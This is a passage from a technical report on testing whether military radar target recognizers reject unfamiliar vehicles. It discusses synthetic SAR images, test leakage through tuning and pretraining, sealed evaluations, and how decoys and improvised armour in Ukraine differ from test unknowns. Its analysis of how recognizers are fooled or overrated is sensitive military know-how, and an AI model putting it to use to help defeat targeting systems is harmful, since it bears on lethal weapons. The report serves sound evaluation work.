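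Research on photo classifiers has used similar tests. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) added altered images of known classes, which the detector should accept, to the usual known and unknown groups. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) also counts such images as known. By the same rule, a simulated image of a T-72 should count as a T-72. The strength of the cue has to be measured for each recognizer and simulator, because *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) found that the relative difficulty of detecting new classes and new image types depends on how close each is to the training data.

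Measured unknowns are the hardest group to fill, because testers simulate mainly the vehicles they cannot measure. Testers can instead withhold a vehicle they have measured and use it as an unknown. Li, Ren and colleagues, in *Threshold-Free Adaptive Open-Set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition*, withheld the M2, M60 and T-72 from SAMPLE and used only measured images. At the test angle, SAMPLE has 374 measured images of the other seven types and 165 of the withheld ones. Adding each image's synthetic partner would complete all four groups.

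If the recognizer treats measured and simulated versions of the withheld vehicles alike, the tester has some reason to trust simulations of other vehicles. But SAMPLE's models match real vehicles down to the hatches, which isn't possible for a model of an unseen launcher. If the library vehicles have careful models and the launcher has a rough one, the recognizer could use the difference in quality to tell them apart. Simulated known vehicles work best as a control when the tester builds them from the same kind of source, and with the same effort, as the unknown one.

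Testers can also check a result by repeating the test with a second simulator. Camus, Houssay and colleagues gave the same three-dimensional models and materials to Salsa and to MOCEM, which looks for a few standard kinds of reflection instead of tracing rays. Recognizers trained on Salsa's images correctly classified 86.4% of measured MSTAR images, compared with 80.6% for those trained on MOCEM's. If a recognizer rejects a new launcher in Salsa's images but accepts it in MOCEM's, the difference reflects the simulators more than the launcher.

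Inserting simulated objects into real scenes may create another cue at the objects' edges. In their 2024 experiment, Camus and colleagues trained software to find simulated vehicles in measured backgrounds, then inserted a simulated tree and a simulated house in the same way. Software that had only learned to detect insertions would report these too. They also joined untouched MSTAR chips into larger scenes, which contained no insertions. Two detectors reached an average precision (a combined measure of missed targets and false alarms) of 98.3% and 85.1% on these scenes, against 89.3% and 91.4% on measured vehicles that the researchers had inserted. They concluded that the insertion had not biased the results. However, the joined scenes are easier in one respect because they contain no trees or buildings, so the second detector's lower score on them leaves a little doubt.

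Processing the images before the test can reduce the gap between measured and synthetic data. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment*, removed speckle, reduced the number of brightness levels and transferred clutter between images, which made SAMPLE's measured and synthetic images more similar. Testers should still run all four groups afterwards. They can also compare the average brightness and variance of measured and synthetic chips of the same vehicles, separately for the vehicle and the background, because a network can easily exploit a large difference in these figures.

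### Which objects to simulate

Since a simulator accepts any shape, the tester has to decide which shapes are worth testing.

| Test object | What it covers | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible new vehicle | New combinations of hull, turret and weapon | Vehicle analysts and radar engineers | Depends on the designer's guesses |
| Box, cylinder or other simple shape | Basic radar reflections | Anyone who can build and measure the shape | Resembles no vehicle |
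| Image from a generative network | Variations on the training images | Nobody, as there is no object to inspect | May show a library vehicle |
| Unrelated photograph or random noise | Gross failures | Anyone | Usually too easy |

An imagined vehicle's design and its simulated radar image need separate checks. Analysts who know military vehicles can judge whether the hull could carry the weapon and whether an army would want the combination. Radar engineers can check the image only indirectly, by simulating an existing vehicle with similar parts and comparing the result with measured data. For an imagined launcher on a BTR-60 hull, they could start by simulating the BTR-60 itself.

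When Camus, Houssay and colleagues trained recognizers on images from both simulators, accuracy on MSTAR rose to 87.9%, but the recognizers still called 20.4% of measured T-72 images T-62s. If training on simulated images leaves that much confusion between two tanks, a simulated test of one added fuel drum may mostly reflect errors in the simulation. The researchers got similar overall accuracy on another set of measured data, with different vehicles and a different radar, which the team making the synthetic images had never seen. This is good evidence that the method can train recognizers to name vehicles, but it doesn't test whether a simulated unknown gets the same novelty score as a real one.

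Simple shapes, such as MSTAR's SLICY, are far easier to validate because a workshop can build them and a radar can measure them. A tester can use them to find which reflections cause misidentification, for example by adding a long cylinder to a box and checking whether the recognizer labels it a tank. But a high rejection rate on boxes gives little reason to expect a high rate on launchers.

Generated images are made without a geometric model of the object. Radar research has usually produced them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Li and colleagues used a GAN to produce unknowns for training, gave the classifier an extra "unknown" label, and trained the generator to make its images differ from one another. On the MSTAR split that withholds the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, overall accuracy was 91.7%,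 compared with 86.4% for the best rival method. The test images were all real, so the result applies to generated images used for training, not for testing. Li and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, so the gain may not come from the generated images alone.

Generated images are hard to label as test objects because there is no real object to determine the right answer. A generator trained on pictures of T-72s may produce a convincing T-72, which the recognizer should accept. If the image is less convincing, the recognizer may reject it because of traces left by the generator, and nobody can say whether it should. GANs can also be used to make simulated vehicles look more realistic, but Camus, Houssay and colleagues report that this does not work for classes missing from the GAN's own training. Processing would therefore make the library vehicles look more realistic but not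 the unknown ones. Testers can also search a generator for images that the recognizer wrongly accepts, but the share of such images then depends on the search.

Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, made an early comparison of sources of unknown examples for military use. They wanted examples that would help a network learn features that separate unknown objects from known ones, and they gave recommendations for overhead photographs and SAR.

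Later results on civilian images suggest that the best source of unknown examples depends heavily on the kind of image. In *RODEO* (2025), training with random noise as the unknown examples gave an AUROC of 0.64 on a widely used set of small photographs, and training with ImageNet photographs gave 0.87. On head CT scans, noise gave 0.59 and ImageNet gave 0.62, while examples generated to suit the scans gave 0.87. Radar images look even less like photographs than CT scans do, so ImageNet would probably be a poor source for them too, though *RODEO*'s comparison included no radar data.

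Objects that no sensor could record are a weak test because they are too easy to reject. In the latent-space study, all four networks flagged every one of the 14,400 photographs and noise images, so these images could not be used to compare the networks. Adding such images to a test can also hide a failure. A recognizer that rejects only 66 of 165 unknown vehicles has a detection rate of 40%, but if the test also includes 7,200 noise images and the recognizer rejects them all, the rate rises to 98.7%.

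A simulated vehicle might be impossible in a less obvious way, with a turret floating above its hull or a shadow pointing towards the radar. If the recognizer rejects it, the defect may be the reason. Since no real vehicle will have that defect, the rejection would then not show how the recognizer handles unfamiliar vehicles. An acceptance is more informative, since a recognizer that identifies random noise or a vehicle with a floating turret as a T-72 clearly has a fault. Such images are useful for a quick check before the main test, provided their results are kept out of the detection rate.

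## Keeping test unknowns out of development

A test vehicle is unknown only if nobody used it to build the recognizer. Leaving the BMP-2 out of the training images doesn't guarantee this. Developers can still use its images to set the rejection threshold, choose between methods or decide when to stop training. They may also show it to the network as an example to reject, or start from a network that somebody else trained on pictures of it. The recognizer may then reject the BMP-2 more often than it would reject a vehicle that played no part in its development.

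### Tuning on the test

Recognizer A, one of the two invented recognizers compared earlier, rejected 20% of the unknowns at the threshold set from its known images. Developers who could see the unknowns' scores would choose the lower threshold of 38, which rejects all ten unknowns but also one more known image. That choice may be sensible, but the new detection rate of 100% is measured on the same ten images they used to choose the threshold. A new vehicle that scores around 30 would still get a library name.

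Choosing between methods can inflate a score too. Suppose developers test 20 methods on the same 100 unknown images, and each method has a true rejection rate of 60%. If the images and the methods' errors are independent, each result has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will reject about 69% on average. Reporting only that result would overstate the method's performance by about nine points. In practice, methods share some of their mistakes, which reduces the inflation. However, 100 images often show only two or three vehicles, so the images are not independent, and this increases the inflation.

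*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that many researchers whose software answers questions about pictures tuned it on the test set, because their data set had no separate part for tuning. Settings and stopping times had a large effect on accuracy for yes/no and number questions, and choosing them on the test set inflated the scores.

Repeated runs on one test also leak information about it into development, even when different people do the runs. Anyone who uses the popular MSTAR split today can read which methods worked on it before starting.

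Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, report that scores on the usual photo benchmarks have become too high to compare recent methods. On three new benchmarks, recent methods struggled to varying degrees and none was consistently best. This doesn't prove that tuning produced the old high scores, because the new benchmarks are also harder by design.

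### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much a score can depend on reusing the same unknowns. Their procedure, OD-test, uses one set of outliers to fit the reject rule and another to score it:

1. Split the known images into training, validation and test parts, and build the detector from the training part.
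2. Pick one outlier set and fit the reject rule to separate it from the validation images. For the softmax score, this only means choosing the best threshold.
3. Measure the rule's accuracy on the known test images and on a different outlier set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every combination of outlier sets, and average the results.

The researchers used seven public image sets, ranging from handwritten digits to small colour photographs, and added random noise as another source of outliers. They ran more than 10,000 experiments. For each method, they compared results on 46 pairs of data sets, which used the same outliers for fitting and scoring, with results on 308 triplets, which used different outliers for fitting than for scoring. Known and unknown images had equal weight, so guessing would score 50%.

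Accuracy dropped most for the most direct approach, a network trained to tell the known images from one outlier set. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with two data sets but averaged 68% with three, for both network designs tested. If it still accepted nearly all known images, it rejected only about 36% of the new outliers. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the first outlier set, the more the two-set test overstated its accuracy. ODIN, which applies a threshold to an adjusted softmax score, did best on realistic images, but its accuracy still averaged below 80%.

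The 68% does not predict the result for military vehicles, because most of the outliers came from entirely different data sets, which differ from the known images in more ways than a T-62 differs from a T-72. But the design transfers easily to MSTAR. A tester who withholds three of the ten types can fit the threshold on one and score on the other two. Any of the three can be the one used for the threshold, so the 120 possible splits give 360 results from the same 120 networks, although each score covers two unknown types instead of three.

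Separate outlier sets don't help if both contain the same false cue. A tester might fit the threshold on the BMP-2 and score it on the BTR-70, but both vehicles probably come from the Huntsville collection, so a rule that responds to Huntsville ground will work on both. The tuning and scoring vehicles should pass the same checks on site and viewing angle as the rest of the test.

Later benchmarks also separate the unknowns used in development from those used in testing. In one part of *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020), researchers tuned the detectors on three randomly chosen outlier sets and scored them on the rest, repeating each evaluation ten times. *OpenOOD v1.5* goes further and uses separate categories of unknowns for training, tuning and scoring. When the known images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, developers may train on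 597 other categories and tune on 20 more, none of which appears in the test.

Its makers list four earlier papers that used test images to choose settings, including the paper that introduced ODIN. They also admit that the training unknowns in their first version overlapped with the test unknowns, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

Developers can also tune without any supplied unknowns. Some use random noise or distorted images of known classes, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that developers must still choose how strong the noise or distortion should be. Its method builds simulated sets of known and unknown images and resamples them during tuning. Radar developers could do something similar by leaving out each library type in turn, finding the threshold that works best across all the omitted types, and training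 the final network on the full library.

### A radar test with two groups of confusers

Flynn and colleagues kept some unknowns out of training in a test on SAMPLE+, which adds MSTAR vehicles to the SAMPLE set. The recognizer was supposed to name ten mission targets. Three other types served as in-library confusers, and all remaining types served as out-of-library confusers. The training data were synthetic images of the mission targets and in-library confusers, plus 0 to 250 measured images of the same types. The test used the rest of the measured images.

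The novelty measure was the length ‖f‖ of a network's feature vector, with short vectors indicating an unknown. Training minimized a different loss for each kind of object:

mission target: −log p_correct + λ · max(50 − ‖f‖, 0)²

confuser: −(1/C) · (log p₁ + … + log p_C) + λ · ‖f‖²

The p values are softmax probabilities, C is the number of types to name, and λ sets the weight of the second term. For a mission target, the loss is lowest when the network names it correctly and its features have a length of at least 50. For a confuser, the loss is lowest when the network gives all types equal probability and the features are close to zero. The published formula also applies the second line to out-of-library confusers, but the description of the training data excludes them, so this is probably a notation error.

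The researchers trained 25 networks for each amount of measured data. They combined the networks by either averaging their outputs or training a small extra network to weight them.

| Measure | Measured training images | One network | 25 networks, averaged | 25 networks, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0 | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.813 |
| AUROC | 250 | 0.912 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| Mission targets named correctly | 0 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
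| Mission targets named correctly | 250 | 86.2% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 0 | 41.2% | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 250 | 71.0% | 74.0% | 76.3% |

The 250 measured images raised a single network's AUROC by 0.089. Averaging 25 such networks added another 0.040, but averaging without measured images made all three results worse.

Overall accuracy counts the mission targets that the recognizer names correctly and the confusers that it rejects, so it depends on the rejection threshold. Flynn and colleagues chose the point on the ROC curve where the share of confusers rejected exceeds the share of mission targets rejected by the most. (They call this a ratio in the text, but their formula uses the difference.) Drawing that curve requires scores for labelled confusers, and they mention no separate set of images for it, so they appear to have set the threshold on the same test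 images they used to measure accuracy.

If so, the figures of 71 to 76% show what the recognizer could do with a threshold suited to these particular confusers. The same rule would set Recognizer A's threshold at 38, where it handles 28 of 30 images correctly, compared with 21 at the threshold set from known images alone. The effect on Flynn and colleagues' results could be much smaller. Their rule doesn't aim for the highest overall accuracy, so another threshold might even have scored better. The problem doesn't affect AUROC or the naming accuracy on mission targets, because neither depends on the threshold.

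The researchers could have solved this by keeping some images of the in-library confusers out of training, using those to set the threshold, and then scoring the out-of-library confusers, much as in OD-test. Instead, they put leftover measured images of the in-library confusers into the test pool. Separate rejection rates for the two groups would show how much of the result comes from types that the networks had already learned to reject. A breakdown by vehicle would also help, because the networks misclassified many confusers as one of just two mission targets.

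### Unknowns in the pretraining data

As with the ship classifiers, a pretrained network may already have trained on the class that testers withhold. For example, a network pretrained on thousands of unlabeled T-72 images may have learned features that distinguish the T-72 from other tanks. If the developers then train it on a library without the T-72, new T-72 images may form a tight group far from every library type, and a distance score will reject them easily. The network can't have learned features in this way for a launcher that nobody has photographed.

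Recent evidence for this is mostly indirect. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, studied image distortions instead of new objects. They argue that most distortions in ImageNet-C, an older test, are no longer unfamiliar to current models, because image collections from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts. Scores on such tests are now close to the maximum, but it is unclear whether the models handle unfamiliar images better or have simply trained on the same distortions. The paper introduces six new distortions to avoid this problem.

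For new objects, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that larger versions of DINOv3, a pretrained image model, were better at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains everyday things such as bottles and apples, which any large photo collection is likely to include. The larger models may have better features in general, or they may have learned more about those objects. The separation of categories in *OpenOOD v1.5* doesn't settle this, because the benchmark exempts large pretrained models from the usual rule about training data.

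Photographs of T-72s are common on the web, so a camera-based recognizer built on a web-trained model has probably already been trained on images of the tank. Radar images of tanks are much rarer, and the risk of earlier exposure for radar recognizers comes mainly from the collections that researchers assemble for pretraining. *SARMAE* (2025) reports that two earlier radar models used 180,000 and 560,000 images, and it introduces a collection of about a million. *SAMBA* (2026) describes a model that was pretrained on 186,000 unlabelled radar images of varied targets and then tested on MSTAR, among other sets.

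A rejection test requires removing every image of the withheld type from such a collection, including images from other data sets, and not just the test images. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, pretrained on an earlier collection without its test images, but they added ATRNet-STAR, which they also used for scoring. That is reasonable for studying how well a model names known types, but not for a rejection test.

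Test unknowns can easily enter development unnoticed through pretraining data. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* lists five target types that appear in both MSTAR and SAMPLE: the 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 and ZSU-23/4. The popular three-type MSTAR split consists of the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, so a developer who removes these from MSTAR but pretrains on SAMPLE has still trained on all three.

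Researchers could measure the effect directly by pretraining two networks, one with T-72s in the collection and one without, then training both on the same library and comparing how often each rejects T-72s. With a web-trained model, outsiders may not know what the collection contained. Testers can instead include a vehicle with no public images and compare its rejection rate with that of a well-photographed vehicle about as similar to the library.

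### Sealed test data

Testers can prevent most of this reuse by withholding the unknowns until scoring. In November 2000, a US defence official asked the ATR Working Group, a body of specialists in the field, for guidelines on standard problem sets. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (Merle, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002) describes sets with portions for development and self-testing, which go to developers, and a sequestered portion for government assessment. Each set also includes the true answers, the required experiments and a standard method of analysis.

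The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has a test centre for such assessments, the COMPrehensive Assessment of Sensor Exploitation (COMPASE) Center. According to AFRL's *COMPASE* overview, the centre has supported independent evaluations for more than 50 programs since 1999. Its staff design experiments, plan data collections, divide the data into training and test sets, and develop problem sets. They then install the developers' software on the centre's machines, check with the developers that it works, run the tests and score the results.

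Running the software on the tester's machines keeps the images from the developer, who could study them even without the answers. DARPA (2026) uses a similar arrangement in a casualty triage competition. After the deadline, administrators collect each team's code and build it into a package that runs inside the evaluators' network. An evaluation program sends the package test data, receives its predictions and produces a report.

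That report can leak information too. If it lists the result for every image, developers can work out which ones were unknowns and tune for the next round. Overall totals reveal less, but a team that submits 20 versions and keeps the best is still using the test to choose between methods. A sealed test therefore needs a limit on the number of runs, and ideally new unknowns each time.

*Definitions and Performance Measures* lists several threats to a fair competition between recognizers. Some developers may have better training data, more knowledge of the test plan, more power to change it, or a better idea of which targets and conditions to expect. Others may have had access to the test data or something very similar, or have taken the same test more often. Supposedly blind data may not be entirely new to everyone. These are reasons to ask every team in a test of unknowns to declare its pretraining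 collections, in-library confusers and earlier runs.

The chapter also recommends telling all teams what proportion of each target type to expect, since an army would have some intelligence about enemy forces. Knowing the proportion of unknowns, however, can reveal where to set the rejection threshold. A team that knows 30% of 1,000 test images show unknowns could rank all the images by novelty score and reject the top 300. Testers can prevent this by withholding the proportion of unknowns, or by sending images one at a time and requiring an answer before sending the next.

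### Hidden novelties in SAIL-ON

DARPA's SAIL-ON program (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) had separate teams invent the unknowns. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) describe one group that built novelty generators and another that built software to detect and handle the novelties. One test environment was the board game Monopoly, in which a novelty might be an extra die or a new board layout.

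Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe the Monopoly tests in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. The software played a series of games, and the rules or the board changed at a point the developers didn't know. The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and kept the generator secret, but they published another generator for practice. They occasionally released a few used novelties for teams to learn from and tested on the rest. They also relied on good faith, since a team could cheat by looking for traces the change left in the software's input.

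Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report detection rates for their own entry and the best competitor, shown in that order in each cell. A detection counted only if the software raised no false alarm before the change.

| Kind of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40% / 20% | 47% / 20% | 48% / 24% |
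| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90% / 80% | 90% / 90% | 75% / 20% |
| Changed representation, such as the order of properties | 52% / 3% | 32% / 13% | 32% / 20% |

The entry detected new classes slightly more often as their difficulty grade rose. Doctor and colleagues explain that the grades refer to how hard it is to adapt to a novelty, so a change can be obvious and still ruin a player's strategy. A test of military recognizers would need grades based on how hard a novelty is to detect.

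The hidden novelties revealed differences between the teams. On medium attribute changes, the entry and its best competitor both reached 90%, but on hard ones the entry scored 75% and the best competitor 20%. A test that stopped at medium difficulty would have missed this gap. The results come from a board game, where the software receives much of the game's state directly, so the percentages are a poor guide to performance on sensor images.

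### Why sealing is not enough

Sealing a test set removes the advantage of tuning to it, provided that the unknown vehicles were also absent from pretraining. But the set still contains only objects that its makers thought of and could obtain, so rejecting them does not establish that a recognizer can handle other unfamiliar objects. If AFRL sealed 300 images of a bulldozer and a truck, the detection rate would be a valid result for those two vehicles but weak evidence about a new missile launcher.

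*Definitions and Performance Measures* treats this as a separate problem from fairness. A perfectly fair test can still fail to predict field performance if it covers too few operating conditions, if its data differ from what a working sensor would record, or if its designers ignore changes in enemy tactics, countermeasures and decoys.

SAIL-ON's use of separate teams reduced the problem, but the teams still shared assumptions. The developers didn't know the individual novelties, but the program had agreed on general categories. In Monopoly, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' software tracked attributes such as rents and the odds of each dice roll. It detected an average of 85% of attribute changes, 45% of new classes and 39% of changed representations. The software did best on the kind of change its developers had prepared it to monitor, though attribute changes may simply be easier to detect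 in that game.

Testers of military recognizers can also run out of unknown targets. Kejriwal and Thomas could release used novelties because their game simulator supports hundreds of them. A test centre with 12 unfamiliar vehicles that releases three after each annual test will run out in four years. It can keep the vehicles secret for longer, but then developers learn less from their failures, and each further run on the same vehicles makes the test slightly less valid. Outside analysts could suggest a wider range of unknowns, but someone would still have to find the vehicles and measure them with a radar.

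## How an adversary's unknowns differ from a developer's

The people who build a test and the army that opposes a recognizer both influence which unfamiliar objects it encounters, but for different reasons. Testers need objects that they can obtain, measure and label. An army wants vehicles that survive and do their job, and sometimes it also wants to deceive its opponent's sensors. This difference could make recognizers look better in tests than they are in the field. The argument has five steps:

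1. Developers choose unknowns from objects that they have data on, can buy or can imagine.
2. Opponents choose from what they can build, modify or disguise, and they may choose after learning how recognizers behave.
3. Some of these objects resemble known targets or harmless objects more closely than the test unknowns did.
4. Recognizers reject such objects less often.
5. The test therefore overstates how often a recognizer will reject unknowns in the field.

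The conclusion also requires the closer objects to be fairly common. If an army fielded one convincing decoy among thousands of tractors and buses, the average detection rate would hardly change.

### What developers can choose from

The repeated use of the same three MSTAR vehicles shows that developers in open research choose from what they have. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a developer may also influence the target set in a formal test. This matters even if nobody cheats, because a vehicle that is easy to obtain for a test was probably also easy for the developer to study while designing the recognizer.

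There is less evidence about classified tests. Armies buy and capture foreign equipment, and a government test centre may have images of vehicles that appear in no public data set. Outsiders can't tell how much those vehicles differ from the unknowns a developer would choose.

Testers can also try to imagine surprises systematically. Researchers led by the US Navy's Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific did this for SAIL-ON, the DARPA program that tested software on hidden novelties. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) maps possible military surprises onto the program's eight levels of novelty.

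In the study's example mission, software flies a fighter that has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers. It succeeds as long as the missiles keep their usual range. When the range increases, the software doesn't detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the launchers shoot down. The study concerned mission software, not image recognizers, so the last column below is an inference from its examples.

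| Level of novelty | Example in the mission | Could an image recognizer notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town or embassy nearby | Yes, as new buildings |
| Agents | A launcher with longer-range missiles | Only if the launcher looks different |
| Actions | A launcher that is really a decoy | Only if the sensor can reveal it |
| Relations | A launcher on more difficult terrain | Yes, as a new background |
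| Interactions | A launcher that drives towards the fighter | Not from one image |
| Rules | No-fire zones for all sides | No |
| Goals | Launchers that hunt the fighter instead of guarding the store | No |
| Events | An enemy fighter that arrives mid-mission | Yes, as another object |

Much of what surprises an army therefore lies outside a rejection test. If a launcher gets a better missile but looks the same, the recognizer has nothing to reject. The decoy and the new terrain do affect a recognizer, and a tester working only from a list of vehicle types could easily overlook them.

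Chadwick and colleagues also graded novelties by difficulty. In their example, missile range follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 kilometres for the easy grade, 55 for medium and 60 for hard, and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3. The grades overlap slightly, so a missile drawn at random from the easy grade would have a longer range than one drawn from the medium grade about 6% of the time. The researchers began with fixed ranges and planned to add this variation later.

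Random variation makes a test less predictable, but the testers still decide what varies and by how much. In this case they also excluded changes that would make the mission easier. Testers can use the mapping to find kinds of surprise they have overlooked, but they can't use it to predict which ones an opponent will choose.

### What opponents can choose from

Unfamiliar military objects reach the battlefield mainly because armies introduce new equipment, crews modify their vehicles for reasons unrelated to recognition, and some units try to deceive sensors or software.

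New equipment is usually the slowest kind of unknown to appear. A tank or launcher takes years to develop, and its army often shows it in parades or exercises before using it in a war. Many new vehicles reuse an older hull, as the SA-9 launcher reuses the BRDM's, so they can look much like a type already in the library.

An opponent can also cause problems for a recognizer without fielding a new vehicle type. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian troops were better equipped than NATO had expected, and their missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced allied aircraft to fly higher, which made targets harder to locate. Images taken from higher up would show familiar tanks from further away and perhaps at a different angle, and a recognizer might give those images high novelty scores.

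The war in Ukraine provides the clearest examples of crews changing their vehicles for reasons other than fooling a recognizer. In 2022, photographs showed Russian tanks with metal cages over their turrets, and both armies later added screens and netting against drones. In 2024, Russian tanks began to appear under sheet-metal shells that covered the turret and most of the hull. Observers called them "turtle tanks", and some looked more like sheds than tanks. The crews wanted protection from drones, so any effect on recognition software was probably incidental.

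These vehicles do not fit the five-step argument neatly. A T-72 under a cage is still a T-72, so by the usual labelling rule the recognizer should accept it. Wrongly rejecting it lowers the acceptance rate for known vehicles but does not directly change the detection rate for unknowns. However, if a recognizer rejects too many caged tanks, its users may raise the threshold, which would make it accept more true unknowns too. The detection rate that testers measured at the old threshold would then no longer apply.

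When a tank has a shed-like shell, even its label is doubtful, because an image may not show which type of tank is underneath. A human analyst might only be willing to call it a tank. For these images, a test plan could count a broad label or a non-declaration as correct.

Crews often improvise this armour, so two tanks of the same type can look quite different, and one caged tank is weak evidence of how others will look. A test set from 2022 would contain no turtle tanks, so testers should record the date of each image and add new examples as the armour changes.

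Deliberate deception fits the argument most closely. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys, and the Kyiv Post's story of the inflatable rocket launcher is one of many accounts of them. These accounts often come from people with an interest in the story, and it is rarely clear who or what identified the target. A drone pilot watching a video screen may have made the mistake, with no recognizer involved. The accounts are therefore poor evidence of how recognizers respond to imitations, although they are good evidence that armies field them.

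It is harder to know whether opponents study recognizers before choosing a disguise. Yu (2022), in *Automatic Target Recognition from an Engineering Perspective*, describes recognition as increasingly adversarial and cites research in which changes too slight for people to notice misled neural networks. But those changes were made to the network's input, which is very different from changing a vehicle in a field. An army that had tested its decoys on a captured recognizer would also have good reason to keep the tests secret, so public reporting is a poor guide to how often this happens.

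### A measurement on footage from Ukraine

Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose image model on footage from the war, without any extra training on the vehicles shown. They measured how well it named vehicles, not how well it rejected unknowns. They cropped 289 images of vehicles from three public videos and labelled them by function, such as armoured personnel carrier, military truck or self-propelled artillery. The model chose the right label for 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third.

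The second video's low quality is the most likely reason for the poor result. The published figures do not separate vehicles with added armour from the rest, so the 45% doesn't measure how cages or shells affect recognition.

In another experiment, the same team added artificial snow, rain, motion blur or blacked-out areas to photographs of dogs, and a breed classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. A test of caged tanks therefore needs uncaged tanks from the same footage for comparison. Otherwise, testers could easily blame the cage for errors caused by blur.

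The team also tried software that groups similar test images and describes what they have in common, to help testers find the causes of errors. On the Ukrainian footage, one group of 57 images came almost entirely from the low-quality video, and the recognizer named only 44% of them correctly. The automatic description listed silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting but not the poor image quality. Testers still need to look at the failures before deciding what caused them.

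### Likeness to known targets and to harmless objects

The third step of the argument compares field objects with test objects, so whether it is true depends on the test. If the test unknowns are a bulldozer and a truck, almost any unfamiliar tank will resemble a T-72 more closely than they do. An opponent will find it much harder to field a closer match if the test unknowns include a T-62 and several careful imitations of a T-72. Testers can therefore weaken this step by including unknowns that closely resemble library types.

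To check the step directly, researchers would need a representative, correctly labelled sample of unfamiliar objects from a real battlefield. Labelling everything in a large area is hard even in peacetime. *Definitions and Performance Measures* considers a recognizer that should raise no more than 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre. At that rate, it would raise only about 14 false alarms across all of Connecticut. To verify the rate, testers would have to identify every relevant object in an area nearly the size of the state, which the chapter calls infeasible.

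Resembling a known target and resembling a harmless object have opposite effects on the score. If an unfamiliar launcher resembles a tank in the library, the recognizer may label it as that tank, which lowers the detection rate for unknowns. If the launcher resembles a farm truck, the recognizer will probably not assign it any library label, which counts as a correct rejection. The user may still overlook a dangerous vehicle, but the detection rate doesn't reflect this. To measure it, testers would need a recognizer with separate labels for "unfamiliar military vehicle" and "harmless object".

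Recognizers seem to reject unknown objects less often when the objects resemble known classes, but most of the evidence comes from graded tests on photographs, such as those by Vaze and colleagues, and even those tests show exceptions. The radar evidence is harder to interpret because MSTAR's data came from two sites. The fourth step is a reasonable starting assumption, but testers should check it for each recognizer.

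### Objections

Intelligence can narrow the range of vehicles an opponent might field. Analysts can track factories, exports and exercises, and testers can simulate a launcher before it reaches the front. Yu recommends preparing a set of possible targets for each application and narrowing the range of scenes, since this makes targets easier to predict and recognition more reliable. Yu also advises developers to model as many possible targets as they can, instead of aiming only for precision.

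This objection weakens the first two steps, because developers can choose from more than the vehicles they already have, and opponents have fewer ways to surprise them. It is strongest for new equipment, which takes years to build, and weaker for armour that a crew can weld on quickly. Even a large alliance can also misjudge what an opponent has, as NATO did in 1999.

Cost and function also limit disguise. A tank has to move and aim, its crew has to see out, and a decoy has to cost much less than the weapon wasted on it. These limits weaken the claims that opponents have a wide choice and that some of their choices will closely resemble known or harmless objects. But the limits can change during a war. Some turtle tanks had poor visibility and a turret that could barely turn, and their crews accepted this in return for protection from drones. A tester in 2021 might well have left such a vehicle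 out of a test set as too impractical.

Another objection is that much of the unfamiliar traffic in a war zone is civilian. Most recognizers will encounter far more vans, tractors and buses than secret launchers, and these civilian vehicles are probably easier to reject than a T-62. This weakens the claim that field unknowns are closer to the library than test unknowns. It also challenges the conclusion itself, because the average detection rate could be higher in the field than in a demanding test.

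A drone over a city will record mostly civilian vehicles, while one over an evacuated front line may record hardly any. Where civilian vehicles are common, even a small error rate matters. If a recognizer mistakes 1% of 10,000 civilian vehicles for targets, it makes 100 potentially deadly errors while rejecting the other 99%. Testers should report results for civilian vehicles separately from those for unfamiliar military ones, so that a high average doesn't hide a failure on either group.

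Finally, testing a recognizer against every conceivable object is a test that no tester could finish and no recognizer could pass. Alblas and colleagues similarly note that testers of vision software in general cannot try every possible input. This objection doesn't affect the first four steps, and it supports the claim that developers can test only a limited range of objects. It does count against responding to the conclusion by refusing to field any recognizer until it has passed such a test. Software that rejected everything would come closest to passing, but it would be useless. Testers have to decide which objects an opponent could plausibly field, and state which ones they left out.

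### Official requirements

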